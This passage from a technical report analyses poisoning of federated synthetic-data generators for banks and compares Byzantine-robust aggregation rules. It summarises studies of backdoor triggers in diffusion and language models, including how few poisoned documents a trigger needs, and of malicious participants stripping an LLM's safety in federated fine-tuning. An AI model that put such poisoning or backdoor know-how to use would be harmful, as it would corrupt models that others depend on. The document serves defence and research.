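Both columns still show 10 percent new payees and 1 percent fraud. The value of 0.1 percent makes the two features independent, since it is 10 percent of 1 percent. The employee has to change the payee entry in only 1 percent of the bank's records. Half of these are frauds changed to show known payees, and the other half are legitimate payments changed to show new ones.

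The effect on the mixture depends on the bank's weight:

| Weight of the poisoned bank | Share of fraud that goes to new payees | Fraud rate, new payees | Fraud rate, known payees |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 60% | 6.00% | 0.44% |
| 0.01 | 59.5% | 5.95% | 0.45% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 5.00% | 0.56% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 3.00% | 0.78% |

With a weight of 0.2, a payment to a new payee is still nine times as likely to be fraudulent as one to a known payee, compared with 13.5 times before. With a weight of 0.6, it is less than four times as likely. A detector that the banks trained on this output would rely less on whether a payee is new, even though each column would look right on its own. The similarity weights in *Fed-TGAN* wouldn't reveal the change.

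Mohus and colleagues tested the attack on centrally trained image models. They replaced photographs of faces so that, for example, an open mouth and lipstick occurred together more often, and trained ten clean and ten poisoned models for each setting. The correlation between the two features in the generated faces rose from 0.13 to 0.48 with a GAN and from 0.02 to 0.20 with a diffusion model. For photographs of food, the correlation between vanilla extract and baking soda rose from 0 to 0.28, but the correlation between olive oil and eggs moved only from −0.14 to −0.12. Attacks on continuous features, such as average colours, had mixed success.

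None of the yes-or-no tests on faces significantly changed how often the single features occurred, but image quality fell by a statistically significant margin in both face tests that used a GAN. Mohus and colleagues argue that a victim would not notice the decline because they would have no clean model for comparison.

In one of the GAN tests, the team varied the share of training data the attacker controlled. The shift grew roughly in proportion to that share and became statistically significant above 10 percent. That threshold probably doesn't apply to fraud. The features in the face experiment were common, so changing their correlation took many replaced photographs, whereas the employee in the example removes all association at a bank by changing one record in a hundred. But generators tend to reproduce rare combinations poorly even without an attack. Mohus and colleagues leave tabular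 data to future work.

The attack is easier to check for in tables than in photographs. The team considers it unrealistic for a victim to know the joint frequencies of all pairs of features, which is a fair assumption for photographs because nobody has listed their features. But a table with 20 columns has only 190 pairs of columns, and a test that counts how often values occur together in each pair, instead of checking columns one at a time, can reveal the change. The attacker could switch to combinations of three columns, but a computer could also check all 1,140 of those.

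Knowing what the counts should be is harder. A bank that holds every first payment to a new payee for a day might really have little fraud among those payments. Mohus and colleagues suggest flagging pairs of features with unusually strong associations and then making those features independent. This would be a bad idea for banks, because fraud detectors rely on columns that are strongly associated with fraud, and the remedy could remove the signals that the generator is meant to reproduce.

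### Hidden triggers in diffusion models

*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (2022) assumes that a user downloads a trained model from a stranger, checks that its images look good and starts using it. The stranger was free to change the training data and the loss. The survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) describes the usual form of the attack: training links a chosen pattern in the starting noise to a chosen output, while other noise still produces normal images. Attackers typically poison 5 to 30 percent of the training images.

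An intruder on a bank's training server has the same freedom over the local copy of the model. But the coordinator then averages that copy with four clean ones. These image experiments had a single trainer, so they don't show whether the trigger would survive the averaging.

A backdoor also works only if someone later supplies its trigger. If each bank draws its starting noise at random with its own software, an attacker elsewhere can't choose that noise. A generator that takes a customer segment or fraud type as an extra input is more exposed, because a user might innocently request the rare segment that activates the backdoor. Letting users request only segments that several banks have in their data would reduce this risk.

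### Triggers in language models

Language models provide the best measurements of how many poisoned examples a trigger needs. They are most relevant to generators of customer histories.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more training text for the larger ones. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally, but 100 were too few to make them respond to the trigger. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

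The same pattern appeared with a second trigger, which switched the output from English to German, and in fine-tuning. When the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except after a trigger, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

Why does so much clean data fail to dilute the poison? The mixture distribution suggests an answer. Let $c$ be some context, such as a trigger phrase, and $x$ what follows it. Then

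$$p(x\mid c)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i(c)\,p_i(x\mid c)}{\sum_i w_i\,p_i(c)} .$$

If $c$ occurs at only one bank, all other terms are zero and that bank's weight cancels out. An ideal model then learns whatever this bank puts after $c$, even if the bank has 1 percent of the records. The bank's weight affects only how quickly the model learns it. The altered link between new payees and fraud works differently, because every bank has payments to new payees and the honest banks pull the average back. The same formula describes how an honest bank E can teach the others about X, so any training good enough to learn X could also learn a trigger.

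Clean examples can help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a model fine-tuned on only a few poisoned examples may not learn the backdoor, but can learn it reliably when the same examples are mixed with clean ones in the same format. Their explanation is that poisoned examples alone leave it unclear which feature goes with the bad behaviour, and the clean ones single out the trigger. A bank that tests suspicious records by fine-tuning a model on them alone could therefore underestimate the risk. The experiments covered language models and an image classifier, all trained centrally rather than federated.

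Souly and colleagues studied only a narrow range of triggers and did not assess whether triggers planted at the start survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. They found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Honest banks provide such training every round, but a dishonest bank can renew the trigger every round too.

### Federated fine-tuning

Experiments with several participants suggest that averaging offers little protection. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026), poisoning 2 percent of the examples at affected participants made the trigger work more than 70 percent of the time, without noticeably reducing quality elsewhere. The backdoor reached full strength in fewer rounds when more participants had poisoned data.

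Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, tested an attack without a trigger. Ten participants with 500 examples each fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B through small add-on matrices, with three chosen at random to take part in each round. Honest participants trained on ordinary conversations from one of two collections, and malicious ones trained on harmful answers. For the safety score below, another model judged responses to harmful requests. The usefulness score comes from a standard conversation test. Higher is better for both.

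| Malicious participants | Safety, first collection | Usefulness | Safety, second collection | Usefulness |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 75.77 | 2.72 | 53.85 | 4.17 |
| 2 | 20.77 | 3.18 | 10.58 | 3.78 |
| 3 | 14.81 | 3.18 | 7.88 | 3.95 |
| 5 | 7.69 | 3.34 | 5.00 | 3.88 |

Two malicious participants out of ten, the same share as one bank out of five, removed most of the model's safety. In the first collection usefulness rose, so a coordinator who tested only general quality would have thought training was going well. The share of relevant records probably again explains why the effect was so large. Ordinary conversations contain few harmful requests, so the malicious participants supplied most of the examples of how to answer them. Drawing three participants at random also helped the attackers. About half of the rounds included at least one malicious participant, and in those rounds the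 attackers had at least a third of the weight. Five banks that all take part in every round would avoid these peaks in the attackers' weight.

With three malicious participants and the first collection, seven standard robust aggregation rules gave little protection, and safety scores were between 11 and 21. Tao and colleagues instead used a simple classifier to estimate how likely each update to the first layer is to be malicious. The server then lowers the weight of suspicious participants. The three versions of this defence scored between 66 and 77, close to the result without an attack.

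The classifier learns from labelled examples of honest and malicious updates, which the researchers produced beforehand with the same kinds of data the participants used. To produce such examples, banks would have to guess the attack in advance. The classifier also works poorly with a different base model and requires every participant to start from the same random values. Its precision falls as the shared model changes during training. One version avoids this decline by having each participant train a second copy of the add-on matrices just for inspection, but a participant who controls its own software could train that copy on clean data.

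The 250-document figure doesn't convert directly into a number of payments. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. If a transaction takes ten tokens, 250 documents are equivalent to 42,000 transactions, or 42 percent of bank E's records. A shorter trigger with a simpler effect might need far fewer, but nobody appears to have measured how many are needed for models of customer histories.

Banks can at least make triggers harder to hide by leaving out free-text fields, such as payment references, and allowing only transaction codes that several banks use. A trigger works best in a context that appears in no honest bank's data, and free-text fields offer an unlimited supply of such contexts. Under these restrictions, an attacker has to build the trigger from ordinary codes, where honest banks' records are more likely to counteract it.

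## Choosing an aggregation rule

The aggregation rule is the formula the coordinator uses to combine the banks' updates. If an intruder rewrites a bank's update, keeping free text out of the data doesn't help, but the coordinator can limit the damage by using a robust rule instead of a plain average. Researchers have designed many robust rules, which limit the effect of a minority of arbitrary updates. They call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, through malice or malfunction.

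### How far one bank can move an average

Suppose bank $k$ wants the average update to equal some target $T$. It has to send

$$\Delta_k=\frac{1}{w_k}\Bigl(T-\sum_{i\ne k}w_i\,\Delta_i\Bigr).$$

When the server takes a weighted average of the banks' updates, any bank with nonzero weight can choose an update that moves a parameter to any target value $T$. It can do this for every parameter, so one bank could replace the entire shared model in a single round. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin et al., 2018) starts from this weakness and analyses the median and the trimmed mean as replacements for the average.

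### Six rules

Let $n$ be the number of banks and $f$ the largest number of dishonest banks the coordinator prepares for. In their basic form, all six rules treat banks equally regardless of size.

The coordinate-wise median goes through the model one parameter at a time and takes the middle value:

$$\Delta[j]=\operatorname{median}\bigl(\Delta_1[j],\dots,\Delta_n[j]\bigr).$$

If the coordinator takes the median, an update of a million has no more influence than one just above the middle. The rule works only if most banks are honest, but the coordinator doesn't have to guess $f$, the number of malicious banks.

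The trimmed mean sorts the values of each parameter, drops the $f$ smallest and the $f$ largest, and averages the rest:

$$\Delta[j]=\frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{i=f+1}^{n-f}\Delta_{(i)}[j],$$

where $\Delta_{(i)}[j]$ is the $i$-th smallest value. It keeps more of the honest banks' information than the median does. It also needs an honest majority, and it fails if the coordinator sets $f$ too low.

Krum picks one bank's entire update and discards the others. It gives each update a score, the sum of squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, and chooses the lowest:

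$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert\Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert^2 .$$

Krum assumes that honest updates lie close together, so an update with many near neighbours is probably honest. Its guarantee requires $n>2f+2$ for $n$ banks and $f$ attackers, so it needs at least five banks to tolerate one attacker. With four banks, only one neighbour counts for each update, so a dishonest bank that roughly guessed another bank's update could make that update win. Krum also sends every participant a model that comes from a single bank. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan and colleagues warn that others could partly reconstruct that bank's training data from it.

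Two variants of Krum combine several updates instead of selecting one. Multi-Krum averages the updates with the lowest scores. Bulyan uses Krum to select a group of updates and then, for each parameter, averages the values closest to the group's median. *An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies* (2020) gives Bulyan's limit as $(n-3)/4$ attackers among $n$ banks, so tolerating one attacker requires at least seven banks.

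The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates:

$$\Delta=\arg\min_{v}\sum_i\lVert v-\Delta_i\rVert .$$

The geometric median minimizes the sum of the distances to the updates, without squaring them, so each update pulls on the result equally, however far away it is. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) proved that a method built on the geometric median works when up to slightly less than half of the machines misbehave, even if different machines do so in each round.

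Norm clipping keeps the average but shortens any update longer than a limit $M$:

$$\Delta=\frac1n\sum_i\Delta_i\,\min\Bigl(1,\frac{M}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\Bigr).$$

Centred clipping measures the length from the previous round's result $v$ instead of from zero:

$$\Delta=v+\frac1n\sum_i(\Delta_i-v)\,\min\Bigl(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert\Delta_i-v\rVert}\Bigr).$$

It is meant to stop attackers who shift the model slightly in the same direction over many rounds. Neither formula contains $f$, but both rules protect the model only if most of the banks are honest. Clipping limits a dishonest bank's influence only within each round, so the bank can shift the model further in the next one.

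### One parameter, five banks

Suppose banks A to E send honest updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 5.0 for one parameter. Bank E's update is large because of the mule-account pattern X. The coordinator prepares for one dishonest bank, clips norms at 2, and uses centred clipping with $v=1$ and $\tau=0.5$.

| Rule | All honest | D sends −10 | D sends 5.0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unweighted mean | 1.84 | −0.40 | 2.60 |
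| Median (also the geometric median) | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.10 | 1.00 | 2.37 |
| Krum | 1.00 or 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Norm clipping | 1.24 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| Centred clipping | 1.14 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

In the first column, Krum has a tie between updates A and B. Each has two neighbours at a distance of 0.1 and scores 0.02, while E scores 29.65. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum would all return the same results if E had sent 1.4, so E's information is lost even though everyone was honest.

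When D sends −10, the mean changes sign and the robust rules barely react. The trimmed mean has more trouble in the last column, where it drops one of the two values of 5.0 and keeps the other. The result is still no higher than the highest honest value. This always holds, because at least one of the $f+1$ largest values is honest, so whatever remains after trimming lies within the honest banks' range. But an unusual honest update like E's widens that range and gives a dishonest bank more room to move the result. With E at 5.0, D can move the trimmed mean anywhere between 1.00 and 2.37. If E had sent 1.0, D could have moved it no higher than 1.03.

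Of the rules in the table, only the two clipping rules always let E contribute something, and for the same reason they always let D contribute too. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) reports that a fixed clipping limit improves robustness against some attacks but is useless or even harmful against others.

### Unequal weights

The average of the honest updates, weighted by bank size, is 1.07. This is close to the median because the weights had already reduced E's influence to almost nothing. So the coordinator might want to keep the weights and also make the rule robust.

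The size-weighted median is found by sorting the values and adding up the banks' weights from the bottom until they reach one half. Bank A has a weight of 0.60, so the result is always A's value. The weighted geometric median minimizes the weighted sum of distances to the banks' updates. Moving a distance $d$ away from A's update adds $0.60\,d$ to that sum and subtracts at most $0.40\,d$ for the other four banks, so the minimum is at A's update. With size weights, both rules would return bank A's update and offer no protection if the intruder were at A.

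Square-root weights avoid this, because A's weight falls to 0.40. If A then sent 100, the weighted median would be 1.2, D's honest value. Capping each bank's weight would also work. Clipping can be used with any weights, but how well it protects depends on them. With a limit of 2, a bank can move the average by at most four times its weight, which is 2.4 for A at a weight of 0.60 and 0.04 for E at a weight of 0.01.

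Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, observe that robust methods usually remove suspected attackers and weight the remaining participants equally. In their method, the coordinator instead learns the weights that minimize the weighted loss after the next step. No weight may exceed a cap, and only a fixed number of participants may have a weight above zero. The method is intended for groups such as financial institutions, but they tested it on 200 participants training image classifiers. When 40 percent of participants flipped labels on the CIFAR10 photographs and the data differed moderately between participants, the learned weights gave an accuracy of 70.5 percent, compared with 62.2 percent for the best other rule.

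This method puts a bank like E at a disadvantage, because a high loss lowers a participant's weight and E's loss stays high for as long as the shared generator can't produce X. There is also little to learn with five banks, because if the coordinator excludes one and caps each weight at a quarter, the other four must get equal weights.

### Whole model or layer by layer

Krum, the geometric median and clipping all depend on distances, which the coordinator can measure over the whole model or separately in each layer. The choice matters because a poisoned update can be large in a few layers and normal in the rest.

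A network like that of Sattarov and colleagues has about 3 million parameters, of which 200 might encode 100 transaction codes. If two honest updates typically differ by 0.01 in every parameter, the squared distance between them is about 300 over the whole model. An attacker who shifts 20 of the encoding parameters by 1.0 adds 20 to that distance, and this 7 percent increase could easily go unnoticed. Within the encoding layer alone, the normal squared distance is 0.02, so the same attack raises it about a thousandfold.

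Measuring by layer therefore catches concentrated changes much better, but an honest update from E for a transaction code that only its customers use would look the same. Layer-by-layer Krum can also combine bank A's first layer with bank C's second. Because a network's second layer is trained on the output of its own first layer, this combination may work worse than either bank's model. The median and the trimmed mean mix the banks' models parameter by parameter. If the banks take only a few local steps per round, as they should anyway to limit drift, their copies stay close and the mixing does less harm.

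A reasonable compromise is to clip by layer and to leave the choice of whole updates to measures over the full model.

### Why rare records disappear

The guarantees for robust rules apply to parameters, not records. A rule is usually called robust if the squared distance between its result and the honest banks' mean is at most $\kappa$ times the spread of the honest updates around that mean, for some constant $\kappa$. In the example with five honest banks, the trimmed mean misses the honest mean by $1.84-1.10=0.74$, or 0.55 when squared. The average squared spread is 2.51, which gives a ratio of 0.22. For five banks and a trimming of one, the guaranteed $\kappa$ without attackers is 0.25, so the trimmed mean meets the guarantee even though it discards everything E contributed about X.

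Under federated averaging with size weights, E's push of 5.0 on a parameter that only X needs moves the shared model by just 0.05. But E pushes again in every round until the generator produces X about as often as the mixture contains it, 200 times per million records. With the median, the other four banks outvote E in every round, so more rounds don't help.

Suppose each of the five banks has one fraud pattern that no other bank has, and each pattern depends on its own parameter. Each bank then sends 1 for its own parameter and 0 for the other four. The plain average gives every parameter 0.2. The median and the trimmed mean give 0 everywhere, so the generator learns none of the patterns. Krum scores all five updates equally and selects one. The geometric median, like the plain average, gives 0.2 everywhere because the five updates are equally far apart. It does better than the median here,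 but if four banks send identical updates and only bank E's differs, E's update has no effect on the result under either rule.

Banks that build generators from counts instead of parameters must also choose an aggregation rule. Only bank E has pattern X, so the median share of that pattern is zero, and taking the median would remove it. Pooling the counts limits each bank's influence, much as clipping does, because no bank can shift a pooled share by more than its own share of the records, provided that the coordinator checks the totals. Banks that use counts therefore have less need for a robust rule.

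### Few tests on generators

Hardly anyone has tested these rules on a federated generator. Jin and Li knew of no earlier defence for federated GANs when they proposed FedDetect, and the one robust rule they compared it with, which did badly, is not among the six above. Around the same time, *Generating Synthetic Data in a Secure Federated General Adversarial Networks* (2022), which describes a system for health registries, said that existing federated GANs with a central server don't work when participants may be Byzantine. *Efficient Ring-topology Decentralized Federated Learning with Deep Generative Models* (2021) proposes a framework for generators but tests malicious participants with an image classifier. Seven robust rules failed to protect the language models of Tao and colleagues, which do generate text, but the attack and the scores concerned harmful answers.

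No one appears to have published a test of the median, the trimmed mean or Krum on a federated generator of tabular data. Results for classifiers are a poor substitute because a classifier can lose a pattern that occurs in one record out of 5,000 while its accuracy falls by no more than 0.02 percentage points, whereas a generator that loses the same pattern has failed at the task the other banks wanted E for.

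### The 2025 benchmark

The broadest comparison of aggregation rules used classifiers rather than generative models. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (photographs). They trained with either one local step or several local passes per round, and with data that either were alike across participants or differed in the mix of classes, for a total of 2,040 settings. All participants had equal amounts of data and equal weights.

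The table gives averages over the attacks and training conditions. The accuracy columns cover attacks on the updates. Without an attack, the defences averaged 95.1 percent on digits and 71.2 percent on photographs. The last two columns cover attacks that involve poisoned records, mostly hidden triggers. They show how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted, so lower is better.

| Rule | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, photographs | Attack success, digits | Attack success, photographs |
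|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain average | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 | 54.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 61.8 | 69.2 | 62.2 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 | 29.1 | 9.0 |
| Geometric median | 59.5 | 66.8 | 62.5 | 51.7 |
| Norm clipping | 77.9 | 65.4 | 75.6 | 54.5 |
| Centred clipping | 66.8 | 61.9 | 74.1 | 59.8 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 | 22.2 | 17.9 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 | 46.3 |

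In tests on digits, three of the robust rules did worse than the plain average against attacks on the updates. The median was the most dependable of the simple rules in these tests. Norm clipping also did well, but it hardly stopped hidden triggers, because a model can learn a trigger from updates of normal length.

Krum was good at stopping triggers but reduced accuracy. With one local step per round and data that differed across participants, its accuracy on digits under these attacks was 75.7 percent, compared with 94.7 percent for the plain average. Krum probably stops triggers partly because it uses only one participant's update per round.

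FLAME groups the updates by direction, clips them at the median length and adds noise. FLTrust scores best in three of the four columns, but the server needs its own small, clean data set. The server trains on that set, ignores updates that point away from the resulting update, and rescales the others to match its length. For banks, the coordinator would need a data set of real payments. If those payments didn't include X, FLTrust could give E little or no weight.

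Nearly every rule performs worse when participants' data differ. In tests on digits, the median's accuracy under attack fell from 91.9 percent on similar data to 52.3 percent on differing data with one local step, and from 85.9 to 59.7 percent with several passes. One reason is that some attacks stay within the normal distance between honest updates, which grows when the data differ. Under one such attack, with several passes, the defences' average accuracy was 91.4 percent on similar data and 35.2 percent on differing data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is almost no robust defence for participants whose data differ.

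Most rules were more robust to attacks on updates when participants trained for several passes per round, but fewer passes help against drift. We don't know how this conflict affects generators. The benchmark also had no participant as small as bank E, and it varied only the mix of classes, not the relations between columns.

### The price of guessing wrong

The coordinator never knows the number of dishonest banks, $f$, so it has to choose an estimate, $\hat f$, to prepare for. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) analyzes the effects of underestimating and overestimating $f$.

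If $\hat f$ is too small, the error can be arbitrarily large. In the one-parameter example, suppose C and D both send 100 but the coordinator trims only one value at each end. One 100 remains, and the trimmed mean is 35.4.

If $\hat f$ is large enough, the constant $\kappa$ in the guarantee can't be smaller than

$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f},$$

and a suitable rule comes within a constant factor of this. The fraction grows with $\hat f$ even when $f$ stays the same. For five banks that are all honest, it is 0.25 when the coordinator prepares for one attacker and 0.67 when it prepares for two. If there really are two attackers, it is 2. The resulting error is also proportional to how much the honest banks differ, so a federation of identical banks would pay nothing. Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, had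 already proved the same tendency for the case without attackers.

The proof that this drawback is unavoidable uses a situation much like bank E's, in which $\hat f$ honest participants have a different optimum from the rest. A rule that can withstand $\hat f$ attackers must be able to ignore any group of that size, even an honest one, because it cannot distinguish honest participants from attackers.

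One experiment tested the trimmed mean with sixteen participants, who each held 3,125 CIFAR10 photographs and trained a classifier together. In some runs, four of them sent random numbers. Guessing would give an accuracy of 10 percent.

| Attackers | Prepared for | Accuracy, very different data | Accuracy, similar data |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 62.3 | 79.5 |
| 0 | 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 |
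| 0 | 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 |
| 4 | 3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 4 | 7 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

When participants had similar data, preparing for too many attackers lowered accuracy by two or three percentage points. When their data were very different, it lowered accuracy by up to 22 points, even without an attack. Preparing for one attacker too few was worse and made the model nearly useless. If five banks trim one value at each end, they discard 40 percent of all values. The closest result for sixteen participants comes from preparing for three attackers, which discards 37.5 percent of values and lowered accuracy by almost 14 points. This rough comparison suggests that a small group of banks with different data would lose a lot of accuracy by using a trimmed mean.

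If each of five banks has a 5 percent risk of a break-in, as in the earlier example, preparing for one attacker is unnecessary in 77 percent of cases, because no bank is compromised, and insufficient in 2.3 percent, because two or more are. Larger federations can get about the same protection with a smaller penalty. With twenty banks, preparing for three attackers is insufficient in 1.6 percent of cases, and the penalty fraction when there are no attackers is 0.18 instead of 0.25.

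### Choosing by size and threat

The next table shows how many attackers each family of rules can formally withstand. The last column gives the fraction for a rule that prepares for one attacker when there is none.

| Banks | Median, trimmed mean | Krum | Bulyan | Cost without an attack |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.17 |
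| 10 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 0.05 |

With only three or four banks, a robust aggregation rule offers too little protection to justify its drawbacks. Such a group should cap each bank's weight in the average, clip every update by layer, and rely on contracts and audits to address the remaining risk. It can set an initial clipping limit using trial rounds on artificial data.

Five to nine banks can also update the model with the clipped average and use the median as an alarm. The coordinator computes both in each round and asks someone to investigate if they stay far apart. In the example, the honest updates give a clipped average of 1.24 and a median of 1.10, and the gap can be traced directly to E. This keeps X in the generator while people find out where it comes from. The coordinator has to see each bank's update, which secure aggregation would prevent. If the banks have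 good reason to think one of them is compromised and can't find out which, they should switch to the median and accept that X will fade.

A trimmed mean that tolerates one or two attackers becomes practical with about ten or more banks, especially if each fraud pattern appears at several of them. Trimming even one value still removes a pattern found at only one bank, but a pattern found at three banks survives when two values are trimmed.

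The choice of rule depends as much on the likely threat as on the number of banks. Clipping is enough for faults such as a crashed training run or amounts in the wrong currency, because these tend to produce huge updates. The median or the trimmed mean is better suited to an intruder who can write the update. *Byzantine Failures Harm the Generalization of Robust Distributed Learning Algorithms* (2025) proves that altered updates can damage robust training more than altered records can, so running the training program on hardware that the bank's own staff can't tamper with removes the more serious of these two threats. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) consider it unrealistic for attackers to breach several well-guarded institutions and coordinate them. In their tests on classifiers, however, attackers who acted independently still got past eight defences.

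None of the six rules is a good defense against a dishonest employee who alters records. Zhang and colleagues recommend Krum and Multi-Krum against poisoned data, but with a generator, these rules would discard the rare patterns of every honest bank to block those of one dishonest employee. Banks whose main worry is this kind of tampering should put their effort into checking the generator's output.

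## Telling an unusual honest bank from a poisoner

Suppose bank E's update stands out in every round and the coordinator wants to know why. E's customers may include mule accounts, with 2,000 records showing pattern X, or an employee at E may have made up those 2,000 records when no real accounts show X. The table is identical in both cases and the bank's software trains on it as usual, so the updates are also identical in every round.

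But the correct generator depends on whether X is real. X should appear in 200 of every million generated records if it is real, and in none if the employee invented it. A rule that uses only the updates produces the same generator in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one. A compromise of 100 per million is wrong in both. Randomising the decision doesn't help, because the chance of keeping X would still be the same in both cases.

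The coordinator can't tell an unusual honest bank from a poisoner by their updates alone, even with a longer history of updates or a more complicated rule. It needs either information from another source or an assumption about how honest and dishonest banks behave, and a wrong assumption will exclude honest banks or admit poisoners.

### How much error is unavoidable

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, turned this kind of argument into a theorem. They first measure how much the honest participants differ. Let $H$ be the set of honest participants, $L_i$ the loss at participant $i$, and $L_H$ the unweighted average of the honest losses. The participants satisfy $(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity if, for every setting $\theta$ of the parameters,

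$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert\nabla L_i(\theta)-\nabla L_H(\theta)\rVert^2\;\le\;G^2+B^2\,\lVert\nabla L_H(\theta)\rVert^2 .$$

The left side is the spread of the honest gradients. At the best shared model the average gradient is zero, so $G$ limits how much the banks' gradients can still differ there. $B$ limits how fast the spread grows as the model moves away from that point. Older theory set $B$ to zero, which doesn't work even for ordinary linear regression, where the spread can grow without limit.

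Now let $f$ of the $n$ participants be dishonest. An algorithm can guarantee a loss within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest honest loss only if

$$\frac fn<\frac{1}{2+B^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon\ge\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2 ,$$

where $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of the average loss. The fraction $1/(2+B^2)$ is the breakdown point. Once the share of attackers reaches it, the error can be arbitrarily large. For one attacker among five banks, the two conditions become $B^2<3$ and $\varepsilon\ge G^2/\bigl(8\mu(3-B^2)\bigr)$:

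| $B^2$ | Breakdown point | Smallest error that one attacker in five can force |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 0.04 $G^2/\mu$ |
| 1 | 33% | 0.06 $G^2/\mu$ |
| 2 | 25% | 0.13 $G^2/\mu$ |
| 2.9 | 20.4% | 1.25 $G^2/\mu$ |
| 3 | 20% | No limit |

With two attackers among five, $B^2$ has to stay below 0.5, and even at $B=0$ the unavoidable error is six times as large as with one attacker.

The proof constructs two worlds. In the version for five banks, bank 1 has the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-10)^2$, which is smallest at $\theta=10$, and bank 5 has the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$, which is smallest at 0. The other three banks' losses are also smallest at 0, but may have much lower curvature. Bank 5 is the liar in the first world, and bank 1 is the liar in the second. Each liar behaves exactly as an honest bank with its loss would, so the two worlds look the same. If the other three banks' losses have a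 curvature of 1, the honest optimum is 2.5 in the first world and 0 in the second, so the best compromise misses both by 1.25. If their curvature is only 0.1, the first optimum moves to 7.7 and the best compromise misses both by 3.8.

So the problem is hardest when a parameter doesn't affect most banks' losses, as happens with a rare pattern. Suppose a parameter matters only for X, and E is the only one of four honest banks with examples of it. Three of the gradients are zero and E's is $g$. Their average is $g/4$ and their spread is $3g^2/16$, three times the squared average. If $g$ keeps growing with the distance from E's optimum, as it does for a quadratic loss, then $B^2$ must be at least 3, which is exactly the value at which one attacker among five banks removes every guarantee.

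Recruiting more banks that lack X doesn't help. If $k$ of $m$ honest banks share a pattern equally, the same calculation gives $B^2=m/k-1$, and the condition on the share of attackers simplifies to $f<k$, which doesn't depend on $m$. A pattern is therefore safe from one attacker only if at least two honest banks have it, and from two attackers only if at least three do.

The theorem assumes that the average honest loss is smooth and strongly convex, so it curves upward everywhere and has a single lowest point. Neural networks don't satisfy this assumption, but Allouah and colleagues also give a version for other smooth losses. This version has the same breakdown point and limits how close training can get to a zero average gradient. It fits diffusion models fairly well, since every bank minimises the same kind of loss. The theorem doesn't cover GANs, whose two networks train against each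 other, but the two-worlds argument still applies to them because it doesn't depend on how the banks compute their updates.

An experiment with a simple classifier of handwritten digits agrees with the theory. Ten honest participants each held images of a single digit, and one to nine attackers reversed the sign of their updates. The median, trimmed mean, Krum and geometric median, all with an extra mixing step, failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the participants, whereas earlier theory had put the limit at half.

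### Mixing updates before combining them

The defences in the rest of this section have been tested on image classifiers, so the accuracy figures below show only roughly what would happen to a model that generates payments.

Robust aggregation rules can fail even without an attacker. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a digit classifier with 20 honest participants who held different data, and made each digit rarer than the one before. Plain averaging reached 98.8 percent accuracy, Krum 89.9, the geometric median 82.6 and the median 80.4. The weaker models had learned only the two or three most common digits.

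The same team designed a mimic attack, in which every attacker copies the update of one honest participant, so that update counts several times. With 5 attackers among 25 participants and data that differed between them, accuracy fell to 37.3 percent with Krum and 64.3 percent with the median, compared with 92.7 percent for the plain average. Inspecting updates one at a time can't expose the copies as false, because each is a genuine update. An intruder at one bank can't see the other banks' updates and would struggle to do this deliberately, but two subsidiaries with the same customers could do it by accident.

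The proposed remedy, bucketing, has three steps:

1. The coordinator shuffles the updates and divides them into buckets of $s$.
2. It averages the updates within each bucket.
3. It applies a robust rule, such as the median, to the bucket averages.

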